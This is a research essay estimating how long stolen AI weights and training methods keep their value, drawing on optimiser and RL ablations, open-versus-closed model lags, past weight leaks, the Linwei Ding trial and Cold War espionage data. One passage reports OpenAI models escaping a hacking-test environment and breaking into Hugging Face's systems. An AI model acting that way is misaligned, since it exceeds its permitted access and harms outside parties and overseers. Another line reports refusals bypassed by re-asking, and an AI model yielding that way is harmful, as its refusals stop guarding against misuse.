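The best way to test a supposedly better training method is to compare it with a well-tuned rival at several model sizes. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimisers in this way, some of which were said to train models twice as fast. They found that many of these claims came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. In one widely copied recipe, changing a single setting made AdamW up to twice as fast. The best alternatives were up to 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW for models with 0.1 billion weights, but only about 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion.

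The best optimiser also depended on the training setup. Muon, an optimiser from the NanoGPT speedrun, did best with moderate amounts of text, but two others overtook it when the models trained on much more. A parallel study by another team ranked Muon below Mars, an optimiser that Wen and colleagues had found slower than Muon. Wen and colleagues suspect that the results differ because the other team used smaller batches of text, and that the teams chose different batch sizes because of their hardware. A stolen optimiser might therefore not be the best one for a thief with different chips.

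Despite the shrinking advantage, some methods from small experiments do reach large models. The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, adopted Muon or a variant of it. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported training a model to GPT-2's level for about $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. Many of his latest improvements came from the speedrun, which uses smaller models. Cheaper computing also contributed to the fall in cost, which was about 2.5-fold a year.

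### Reinforcement learning

The experiments so far concern pre-training, but recent models owe many of their abilities to reinforcement learning. The largest public set of ablations is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time, mostly training a model with 8 billion weights to solve mathematical problems. They described each recipe by a curve:

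improvement = (*A* − *R*₀) ÷ (1 + (*C*ₘ ÷ *C*)^*B*)

*R*₀ is the share of problems the model solves at the start, *A* is the highest share it can reach with that recipe, and *C* is the compute spent. *C*ₘ is the compute at which the model has made half its possible improvement, and *B* controls how steeply it improves.

Most of the common techniques in the study affected how quickly the model improved but hardly changed the ceiling *A*. A thief who lacks one of these can make up for it with more compute. A few raised the ceiling. Using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, because the program that generates answers and the program that updates the weights had been calculating slightly different probabilities. A developer who doesn't know about this correction can't get the same result by training the same model for longer, so the value of the secret can't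 be expressed as a multiple of compute. Using a larger model may also get round the problem. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that includes later research, reports that a larger model matched the small one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

Khatri and colleagues also found that some recipes that looked better in short runs did worse in long ones. They could often predict this from the early part of the curve, and for their final recipe they correctly predicted the second half of a 100,000-hour run from the first. That recipe used only published techniques, yet it outperformed the four published recipes they compared it with. The experiments showed which techniques to combine, and a thief who stole that knowledge before publication would have avoided much of the expense.

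Gains from reinforcement learning may grow with scale as the gain from the transformer does. Forethought thinks they probably do, partly because a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reinforce its successes, and small models stop improving much sooner than large ones. But nobody has measured how the saving in compute changes with the size of the training run.

### Which methods a new design replaces

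A stolen method keeps its value longer if later methods build on it instead of replacing it, and the transformer is the clearest case. The "retro" version in the ablations was close to the original 2017 design, and the modern version needed only about a quarter less compute. A thief who had taken the original design and never updated those four parts would have lost little efficiency in small runs, though a large model might have been harder to train reliably. Dividing the transformer into experts also builds on the original design.

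Methods for tuning LSTMs did not last as long. Many of the best LSTMs used optimisers other than Adam, which became the standard for transformers. Gundlach and colleagues found that one technique from a leading 2017 LSTM recipe, randomly switching off parts of the network during training, made the model worse on large amounts of web text. Someone who had stolen a company's best LSTM settings in 2016 would have had to discard most of them a few years later.

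A small improvement to a recipe can therefore lose its value when another replaces it, as rotary encoding replaced sinusoidal encoding, or when a new design makes a whole set of improvements irrelevant at once. A new design is less likely to make ways of choosing data irrelevant, since it can usually learn from the same text. The experiments with recipes and text from different years support this, because better data helped both old and new recipes.

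### Methods that companies keep secret

All these experiments use published methods, so none can measure how much more efficient a leading company's private training methods are. Companies have an incentive to keep their best methods secret, so those could be better than the published ones. But they could also be mostly small adjustments to suit the company's own chips, data and model sizes, which would be worth less to a thief. The gap between the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues explain and the 22,000-fold statistical estimate is weak evidence either way, because data, other published methods or errors in either figure could account for it.

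Secret methods that work only in large runs would be the hardest for outsiders to detect. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods might even make small models worse and large ones better, so a researcher with few chips would reject them. A company that has done the large runs knows which methods to keep. A thief with enough chips to use those methods could gain more from a record of the company's results than from the code for any one method, because the thief wouldn't have to repeat the most expensive experiments.

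## How quickly released models are overtaken

Growth rates and experiments indicate only indirectly how soon other people will have a model as good as a stolen one. Release dates and test scores are more direct evidence because they show when better models, or free ones of equal ability, appeared. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Another company released a better model about three months later, and a free equivalent appeared about eight months after GPT-5's release.

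### Why released models stand in for stolen ones

There is no known stolen frontier model to study. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, and no confirmed case appears to have come to light since. At the end of September 2026, Ro Khanna, a Democratic member of Congress, wrote to five American companies asking for records of any attempt by China or another hostile party to get at their weights. *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, Alper's Reuters story about the letters, said there were few known cases of stolen weights. However, OpenAI and Anthropic had reported many cases of Chinese companies training models on answers from the two companies' models.

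In October 2026, US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The accusations described in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* concern conversations and executives' dealings with Saudi Arabia, not model weights. The lack of confirmed weight thefts is only weak evidence that none have happened, since a thief would want to keep quiet and a company might not notice.

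Released models are a good guide to how long stolen ones keep their value, because a stolen copy has the same weights as the original and is overtaken at the same time. A copy might keep its value longer if the thief took it months before release or improved it with further training. But the thief might lack the software that the developer runs with the model, such as search tools, which would make the copy less useful.

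Open-weight models and leaks also show what people do with model weights once they have them. Bengio and colleagues think stolen weights pose similar risks to open weights, but that there are fewer ways to reduce the risks from stolen ones.

### Time at the top

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 held first place for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the longest lead since, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024 and that the leader then changed 17 times by June 2026. The median time in first place was about seven weeks.

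A stolen copy of the leading model can still be nearly as good as the best model after seven weeks, because a new leader may be only slightly better than the old one. GPT-5 lost first place after two months to OpenAI's own GPT-5 Pro, which scored half a point higher. Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for the two models are each nine or ten points wide, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

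How long a stolen model remains the best in the world matters most to a thief who profits only from having the best one, like the algorithmic trader that Pilz and colleagues describe. Even that thief starts with no lead over the developer, who has the same model. Most other thieves should care more about when an equally good model becomes available for free.

### The wait for a free equivalent

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the highest-scoring open model and found the last date on which no model was clearly better. The lag was the time since that date. To allow for uncertainty, they recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it scored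 higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

By this test, open models trailed by four months on average. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. The 5% rule shortens the measured lag, though. When Edwards and Emberson required an open model to have the higher main score, the lag in 2026 rose from four months to six.

The gap in points, which averaged 8 in 2026 (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), suggests that six months is the more accurate estimate. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the best score rose by 9 to 11 points in eight and a half months, depending on the edition of the index. At that pace, frontier developers take six to seven months to gain 8 points.

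These measurements date from the first half of 2026, and open developers have released stronger models since. Moonshot, a Chinese company, published Kimi K3 that summer and K3.1 by late October. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, listed "near-frontier performance" among the reasons American companies were adopting them.

### A copy of GPT-5

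Suppose a thief had copied GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released it. The table uses the scores from Epoch AI's study of how long models lead.

| Date | Model | Developer | Score | Months after GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 | 0 |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.5 | 2.0 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 153.4 | 3.4 |
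| 7 April 2026 | GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | 150.7 | 8.0 |
| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 151.4 | 8.4 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the first model from a rival to pass GPT-5, after three and a half months. Kimi K2.6 was the first clear case of an open model doing so, after almost eight and a half months. GLM-5.1 is a less clear case because it scored slightly below GPT-5 in the May edition of the index and slightly above it in the later one. The order changed because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive. The table also doesn't show whether Z.ai had published the model's weights.

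A less strict comparison gives an earlier date. Moonshot's previous open model, Kimi K2.5, came out on 27 January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5. It scored 148.4, and its uncertainty range overlapped GPT-5's, so it might have counted as matching GPT-5 under the 5% rule.

The wait of more than eight months is longer than Epoch AI's average lag because the lag rises and falls. While no open model outscored GPT-5, the lag grew by a day every day, reaching 8.4 months just before Kimi K2.6 appeared. That release cut it to five months, because Gemini 3 Pro was now the oldest model still ahead of every open model. The average is lower than the peak, but a thief who copies a model on its release day keeps an advantage over open models until the lag peaks.

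OpenAI sold access to GPT-5 from the first day, so for the eight months before April 2026, the main advantage of a stolen copy was that its holder could use it without OpenAI's monitoring and safeguards. From April, anyone could use Kimi K2.6 without them.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released four days after Kimi K2.6, scored within a third of a point of GPT-5 with about a seventh of the estimated training compute. That implies catch-up progress of about 15-fold a year, close to Scher's median of 16-fold. However, Epoch AI labels its compute estimate for GPT-5 speculative.

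Free equivalents took longer to appear in the early years. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems. The post reports that more than a year passed before an open model, Meta's Llama-3-405B, matched GPT-4. Epoch AI's scores are consistent with that. Mixtral 8x22B, a large open model from the French company Mistral, came out 13 months after GPT-4 and still scored almost 5 points lower. The three-month average for 2023 to 2025 therefore includes at least one much longer wait.

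### How the choice of test changes the lag

Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, seemed between three weeks and seven months behind US models, depending on the source. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported excitement that it could match models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.8, then less than three weeks old, at carrying out tasks on their own. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found it level with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older, on an index from Artificial Analysis. But Epoch AI's index put GLM-5.2 three and a half points below GPT-5.4 and just below Gemini 3 Pro, which was seven months old.

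*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 paper from the British government's AI Security Institute, tested how well open models can hack. On 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill such as exploiting a flaw in a website, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take an expert roughly 20 hours, it got only as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

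DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed the same pattern. It was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the simulated attack it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that hadn't been the best at hacking even when it was new. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for a step or because it couldn't follow a long plan through. If the difference is real, a stolen model keeps its advantage longer on extended projects it carries out on its own than on short tasks.

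AISI puts the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The lag measured by Epoch AI grew slightly over roughly the same time. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because AISI measures only hacking and Epoch AI's index covers many subjects. The lag also varies among those subjects. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models about seven months behind on a test of how well models understand photographs of furniture being assembled.

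Most published estimates of how far open-weight models lag are probably too low. These models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and Epoch AI suggests that their developers may tune them more aggressively to the public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post by the people who run WeirdML, compared the two kinds of test and concluded that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Correcting Epoch AI's estimate of four months by that factor would give nearly eight.

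That correction may be too large. To keep their questions secret, private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may serve degraded versions. AISI likewise thinks its set-up slightly underestimated open models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them. A thief deciding whether a stolen copy is worth the trouble would compare it with an open model running properly on the thief's own chips.

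A leading model copied on its release day in 2025 or 2026 would probably have a free equivalent for general use six to nine months later, though an equivalent for demanding tasks could take longer. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the same range in June 2026 for America's lead over China, according to Axios.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, claims that stealing weights could "erase potentially years of technological advantage". "Years" looks too long for a model already on sale. If Moonshot had stolen GPT-5 on its release day, it would have saved at most the roughly eight months it took to build an equivalent. Even a country with no capable developer could have downloaded an open equivalent after the same eight months. "Years" would be more plausible for a model stolen long before release, or for one good enough to speed up the thief's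 own research.

### What happened to leaked weights

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. By mid-March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had written llama.cpp, free software that could run the smallest model on a laptop. Stanford researchers had also turned that model into Alpaca, an assistant that followed instructions, for under $600. They used an authorised copy, but anyone with the leaked files could do similar work, and many hobbyists did.

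Official releases soon replaced the leaked files. Falcon-40B, an open model from the United Arab Emirates, came out on 25 May 2023, according to Epoch AI's data. Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July, about four and a half months after the leak, with a licence that let most companies use it in products. A business that built a product on the leaked weights had risked being sued. People kept using llama.cpp with later models long after they had stopped using the original LLaMA.

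Mistral had a smaller leak in late January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a compressed copy of an old Mistral model built on Llama 2. Enthusiasts converted the file to a more convenient format and blended it with other models. Mistral published Mixtral 8x22B on 17 April, less than three months after the leak, and allowed anyone to use it for any purpose.

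Both leaks came from people who had been given access, and the files were soon public, so nobody gained an exclusive advantage. Neither model was the best in the world. The cases are better evidence of how quickly people adopt free weights and drop them for newer ones than of how long a secret copy of a leading model would keep its value.

### Stolen before release, or never released

A thief who takes a model before its release also gains the time until the release. OpenAI says it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and it released the model seven months later. Someone who stole the weights as soon as training finished would have had a model that nobody could buy for those seven months, and then more than a year before an open model matched it. That total of over a year and a half is far longer than the wait for an open model to match GPT-5 after its release.

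Companies still hold models that are better than those they sell. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the test environment during a test of hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*, one of them was an unreleased model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. A thief with access to a company's internal systems would presumably take such a model over the one on sale.

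Some developers also delayed releasing models or announced ones that most people couldn't use. Axios reported in June 2026 that the Trump administration was still debating how best to release Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of safety and national security concerns. In October, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon about two weeks after the previous version, Argon. The blogger thezvi complained in *AI #192* that nobody could try Carbon yet and that people might have to wait weeks.

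Withholding a model makes a stolen copy more valuable because the public can't buy access to the original. It may also delay free equivalents by preventing distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, withholding a model could delay Chinese developers considerably, though they could still distill weaker models that are on sale.

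The published lags don't account for unreleased models. Epoch AI includes only models with enough public test results, and it notes that leading companies don't always release their best ones. When a company is withholding a better model, the gap between the best existing model and the best free one is larger than the index shows.

### What a pause in training would do

A pause in training by the leading companies would keep a stolen copy among the best models for longer, but it might not delay a free equivalent by much. If every American developer had stopped training for two months in the autumn of 2025, for example, Google might have released Gemini 3 Pro in January 2026 instead of November. A copy of GPT-5 would then have had no better rival for about five and a half months instead of three and a half.

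Moonshot might still have released Kimi K2.6 in April, because the pause wouldn't have covered Chinese companies. The wait for a free equivalent would then have stayed at eight months. But if Moonshot was relying on answers from newer American models, the pause would have slowed it too. A pause by every developer in the world would postpone both dates by about as long as the pause lasted.

If companies kept training models but stopped releasing them, a thief who had already copied a released model would seem closer to the leading companies than they really were. The copy would stay at the top of the public rankings while the company it was stolen from trained better models in private. A thief who could also steal the new models would gain more from the pause in releases, because no one else outside the company would have them.

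A thief can ignore a pause and keep training a stolen copy while everyone else waits. This would add the most to the copy's value if the thief had plenty of chips and good training methods of its own.

### Harmful abilities that outlast the ranking

Tests of hacking ability suggest that open models may take longer than average to match a few closed models. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, produced some of the largest jumps AISI had seen since it began testing. AISI's estimate that open models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months is based on closed models released before those jumps. AISI warns that the estimate doesn't predict whether open developers will repeat the jumps as quickly.

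AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 and found it better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The Decoder suggests that distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, may explain the gap. This is possibly because a developer can't copy an ability from answers that the American models refuse to give. A thief who had taken Mythos Preview's weights in April would not have needed those answers, because they would have had the model itself.

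Kimi K3 is more competitive at tasks other than hacking. Moonshot says that it trails the best closed models overall but did better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. If so, a stolen copy of either of those models could still have offered hacking abilities that no free model matched, even after a free model had overtaken it at some kinds of programming.

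AISI regards the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare, much as Pilz and colleagues suggested. If one of those models is stolen, defenders lose that time against the thief. But Axios pointed out in June 2026 that researchers could already find many of the same bugs as Mythos without such models. That would help defenders and also make a stolen copy less of an advantage.

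A criminal could also save a lot by switching to a newer open model. On hacking tasks that both models always completed, AISI found that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek-V4-Pro $0.28, at the developers' advertised prices. Someone running a stolen copy of Opus 4.5 wouldn't pay Anthropic's profit margin, so the difference in computing costs is probably smaller than the difference in prices. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused hacking tasks only occasionally, and AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

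## How long secret methods stay exclusive

Release dates show when other developers matched a model, but not when they learned how it was built. A stolen training method stops giving a thief an advantage once the thief could have read about it, hired someone who knew it or worked it out unaided. Measuring how long a method stays exclusive requires knowing when a company first had it and when an outsider first did. Both dates are known, even roughly, for only a few AI methods, and the gap between them ranged from zero to a little over a year.

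### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024 and explained little about how it was trained. The company published graphs in which accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more computing time per answer, but it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. DeepSeek put a preview of its own reasoning model online ten weeks after o1-preview's release. On 20 January 2025, a little over four months after the release, DeepSeek published R1 with its weights and a paper describing how it was trained.

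OpenAI may have had the method well before it announced o1. In November 2023 Reuters reported that some OpenAI staff were excited about a project called Q*, which could solve school-level mathematics problems. Reuters later described Q* as the forerunner of the project that became o1. If so, OpenAI had some form of the method at least 14 months before DeepSeek published R1. A thief who copied it in November 2023 might have gained a lead of up to 14 months, compared with four at most for one who copied it on the day o1 was announced. The earlier thief's lead might have been shorter, because OpenAI still had most of a year's work to do on the method.

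The announcement revealed a good deal. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues use "observability" for how much outsiders can infer about a method from a system's behavior. They contrast a subtle training trick, which leaves no obvious signature, with the concept of reasoning models, which outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. After September 2024, every competitor knew that this kind of training worked and could assign people and chips to it with much less risk of wasting them. A secret this easy to observe loses much of its value on the day the product goes on sale, even if no employee leaks it.

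Whether DeepSeek developed its method independently is disputed. In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, DeepSeek published a paper on mathematical reasoning that introduced GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1. Its R1 paper describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, that learned to reason from rewards, without worked examples. R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition for American school students rose from 15.6% to 71% during training. Moonshot published Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model trained in a similar way, on the same day as R1. The fact that two companies finished at the same time suggests that the remaining problems were not very hard once people knew a solution existed.

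OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek training on answers from OpenAI's models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's success partly to distillation from reasoning models. In the version of its paper that *Nature* published that September, DeepSeek replied that it had not deliberately trained on such answers, but that the web pages used to train its base model contained some. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, so nobody could simply have copied it.

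The dispute affects how much credit DeepSeek's researchers deserve, but it matters little for estimating how long the method stayed exclusive. If a competitor can reproduce a method's results within four months with the help of answers from a product sold to the public, then stealing the method saves that competitor about four months. The dispute would matter more for a method that a company uses only in unreleased models, because competitors would have neither the models' answers nor proof that the method works.

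A thief with OpenAI's internal records might also have avoided some failed experiments. DeepSeek's paper lists two approaches that the company tried without success: rewarding the model for each correct step, and having it search through a tree of possible steps. If OpenAI had come to the same conclusions, its records would have let a thief skip both. From January 2025, anyone could read DeepSeek's results for free.

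### Human feedback and two smaller techniques

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use reinforcement learning from human feedback as their example of a valuable stolen method. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published its core technique in June 2017, years before it was of much use for language models. They used it to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games.

The know-how for applying the idea to language models stayed private after 2017. OpenAI published early versions in 2019 and 2020, then the InstructGPT paper in March 2022, which gave details such as the use of about 40 contractors to write and rank answers. A thief who took OpenAI's working notes at the start of 2021 would have been about a year ahead of someone who waited for the InstructGPT paper, but less far ahead of someone who started from the 2020 paper.

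The know-how was hardly secret from at least one competitor, Anthropic. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, two of the six people who wrote the 2017 paper, left OpenAI and helped found the company in 2021. In April 2022, a month after the InstructGPT paper, Anthropic published a paper on its own assistant trained with human feedback. A developer in another country without such staff might still have gained a year by stealing the know-how.

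Other important methods listed in RAND's appendix spread even faster, including speculative decoding, which uses a small model to speed up a large one. Google researchers published it in November 2022, and a DeepMind team published an independently developed equivalent in February 2023. If the first team had not published, the method would have stayed secret for about two more months. Both teams worked for the same parent company, Alphabet, so they may have had more in common than two rivals would. Both presumably had working versions for some time before they published.

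Another example is chain-of-thought prompting, getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Google researchers described it in January 2022, but GPT-3 users were already posting in the summer of 2020 that the model did better at arithmetic when they made it show its working. Anyone with access to a good model could discover the technique by trying it, so a company that kept it secret in 2021 would not have had exclusive use of it.

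Methods that help only in very large training runs could stay exclusive for longer, because few companies can test them. The examples in RAND's appendix can't confirm this, because researchers have published all of them.

### What the Google case shows

Criminal trials establish what a thief took and might also show what it was worth. The best-documented AI case is the trial of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. According to the Justice Department's January 2026 press release, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The material described Google's custom chips, systems built on graphics chips, networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer.

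Most of this concerns the computing system Google uses to train its models rather than the training recipe. The software for spreading a training run over many chips counts as a training-time insight under RAND's definition, but the chip designs fit less well. The designs also have low transferability, which is Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' term for how easily a method can be moved to other models, tasks or hardware. Instructions for running a chip that only Google has are of little use to a company that can't get or build one.

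Ding founded Zhisuan, a company in China, while still working at Google. In November 2023 he circulated a document about Google's computing platform that included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", as quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. He downloaded the files to his own computer the following month, shortly before resigning, and prosecutors charged him in March 2024. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that Zhisuan developed a software platform to help train AI models, but not whether the platform contained anything of Google's.

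Ding's defence argued at trial that there was no evidence he had used the material commercially, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). Courthouse News reports that Ding had earlier told the court he never managed to disclose the secrets to anyone. The jury still convicted him on seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, because neither crime requires the theft to succeed commercially.

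In August 2026 the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts. They required proof that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. The ruling is therefore not evidence of how useful the files were. Chhabria did call the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

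In September, the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months and that the judge thought this too lenient. The Next Web had expected the sentence to depend partly on the value of what Ding took. The low range suggests that the court didn't attach a large financial loss to the theft, which could be because the loss was small or because it was hard to prove.

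The State Department took a stronger position in October 2026, when it imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies. It said Zhisuan had "engaged in, or benefitted from" a significant theft, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Because of the "or", the statement could be true even if Zhisuan gained nothing. China's commerce ministry objected, and the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts.

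Ding's case is poor evidence about how long methods stay valuable, since there is no sign that he used them before his arrest. It does illustrate that having the files isn't enough to benefit from them. He had some of them for almost two years, but his company was young and he had no supercomputer to use them on.

Lawsuits between companies have not shown how many months a stolen secret saves either. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, sued Uber in 2017, alleging that an engineer had taken about 14,000 files before founding a business that Uber bought. The companies settled during the trial in 2018. Uber gave Waymo shares then worth about $245 million and promised not to use its confidential information, while denying that it had done so. The amount reflects both sides' fear of a verdict as well as any benefit to Uber. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired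 xAI's engineers to obtain xAI's secrets, which OpenAI denied. Such claims concern how a company got information rather than how much time the information saved.

American courts sometimes have to estimate how long a defendant would have needed to develop a stolen secret independently. Under the head-start rule, a court can limit damages, or a ban on using the secret, to that period, which is close to the definition of shelf life used here. A verdict that applied the rule to a language model's training recipe would be the most direct evidence available of its shelf life, provided the court had good information about the defendant's own research.

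### How fast secrets leaked in other industries

Economists have better data on older industries than on AI. For *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American manufacturing companies on how soon their rivals learned about new technology. Rivals generally knew of a decision to develop a major new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew in some detail how a new product or process worked within about a year of its development. The information spread through employees who changed jobs, informal contact between engineers, suppliers, customers and patents.

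The simple model's main example also uses a methods lag of one year, though that was chosen as a round number. OpenAI's lead in reasoning models, somewhere between 4 and 14 months, is also consistent with a one-year lag.

Imitators need time and money to make a product even after they learn how it works. In a 1981 study of 48 new products, Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner found that imitating a product took about 70% as long as developing the original and cost about 65% as much. A thief can start imitating sooner than an honest rival, but still has most of the work to do. AI developers can probably imitate a method faster than a chemical company can build a plant, especially if they have the code, but they still need a new training run.

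AI methods could leak more slowly or more quickly than the technology in Mansfield's survey. A training method is a process, and Mansfield found that processes tended to take longer to leak than products. A customer can take a machine apart, but someone who buys access to an AI model sees only its answers. However, many AI researchers work within a few miles of each other in California, where employers generally can't stop staff from joining a competitor. AI researchers also publish far more than engineers at manufacturers did. A year seems a reasonable starting guess for how long a leading American competitor would take to learn a secret method, but a developer abroad with fewer contacts among these researchers could take longer.

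### Two decades of East German espionage

The fullest record of how stolen technology benefited its recipient comes from East Germany, whose secret police, the Stasi, collected industrial secrets from the West throughout the Cold War. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) linked that flow of information to productivity in East and West German industries from 1970 to 1989. It estimated that without the espionage, East German productivity would have been 13.3% lower relative to West Germany's by the end of the Cold War.

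The Stasi logged 189,725 pieces of information over the two decades, each with a date, a source and keywords. In their 2017 working paper, Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to assign each item to one or more industries. They then tested whether the productivity gap with West Germany shrank more in industries that had received more information, after allowing for research spending on both sides and the initial size of the gap. They measured productivity as output after accounting for the labour and equipment used to produce it. An increase of one standard deviation in the flow of information narrowed the gap by 6.9 percentage points, measured in logarithms.

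The Stasi may have aimed its spies at industries that were about to improve anyway. To address this, Glitz and Meyersson looked at information from informants who were already in place at the start of the period, and separately at what happened when informants suddenly stopped reporting. Both approaches gave slightly larger effects. They also found that East German spying had not affected the gap between West Germany and other developed countries, as expected.

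The size of the total effect is less certain than its direction. The working paper put the average productivity gap in 1989 at 189% and estimated that it would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without espionage. If a gap of 189% means that West German productivity was 2.89 times East German productivity, the East's relative productivity would have been only about 2% lower without espionage, far less than the 13.3% in the published version.

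On either estimate, East Germany was still far behind the West after stealing continuously for 20 years. Espionage mattered most in certain industries. In electronics, the working paper estimates that the gap in 1989 would have been 562% without espionage instead of 416%, so the thefts kept the industry from falling much further behind but did not bring it close.

The study also found that a few high-quality items accounted for most of the benefit, which suggests that the number of stolen files is a poor measure of the damage. According to Infobae, only 105 of the roughly 14,000 pages Ding copied contained trade secrets. The gains were largest in industries already close to the West German technological frontier. This supports the argument that methods are worth most to a thief who could nearly have developed them, although such a thief would also have found them soonest on their own.

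Espionage also tended to displace East Germany's own research. The historian Kristie Macrakis, whom Glitz and Meyersson cite, considered the whole programme a failure because the secrecy of spying clashed with the openness that science needs. Glitz and Meyersson agree that espionage hurt domestic research but think the gains outweighed the harm.

China's position in AI somewhat resembles that of East Germany, which relied more on espionage as Western countries tightened restrictions on exporting advanced technology to the communist bloc. But East German companies could seldom hire Western engineers or learn from Western investors, whereas Chinese AI developers read the same papers as everyone else, recruit people trained abroad and are among the leaders in publishing. Stolen methods should therefore give Chinese developers a shorter advantage. East German factories also changed slowly, while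 an AI developer can use a new method in its next training run. The percentages don't apply to AI, but the benefit of stealing methods probably still depends on a few good items and on the recipient's own ability.

### How fast research loses its value

A method can also lose value while it is still secret, if a better one replaces it. Ariel Pakes and Mark Schankerman (1984) used patent renewals to estimate how quickly a company's research stops earning it money. In the European countries they studied, the owner of a patent had to pay a yearly fee to keep it, and a rational owner stops paying when the patent brings in less than the fee. From the share of patents renewed at each age, they estimated that the returns from a patent fell by about 25% a year, a rate that halves them in about 29 months.

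Wendy Li and Bronwyn Hall (2020), in *Depreciation of Business R&D Capital*, studied American high-technology industries between 1987 and 2008. They assumed that companies choose their research spending to maximise profit, and calculated how fast the results would have to lose value to explain the spending they observed. The rates differed by industry and were generally higher than the 15% a year that economists had traditionally assumed. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, where Li worked, uses depreciation rates of about 10% a year for pharmaceutical research (a half-life of about six and a half years), 22% for software publishers (about two years and nine months) and 40% for computer makers (about one year and four months).

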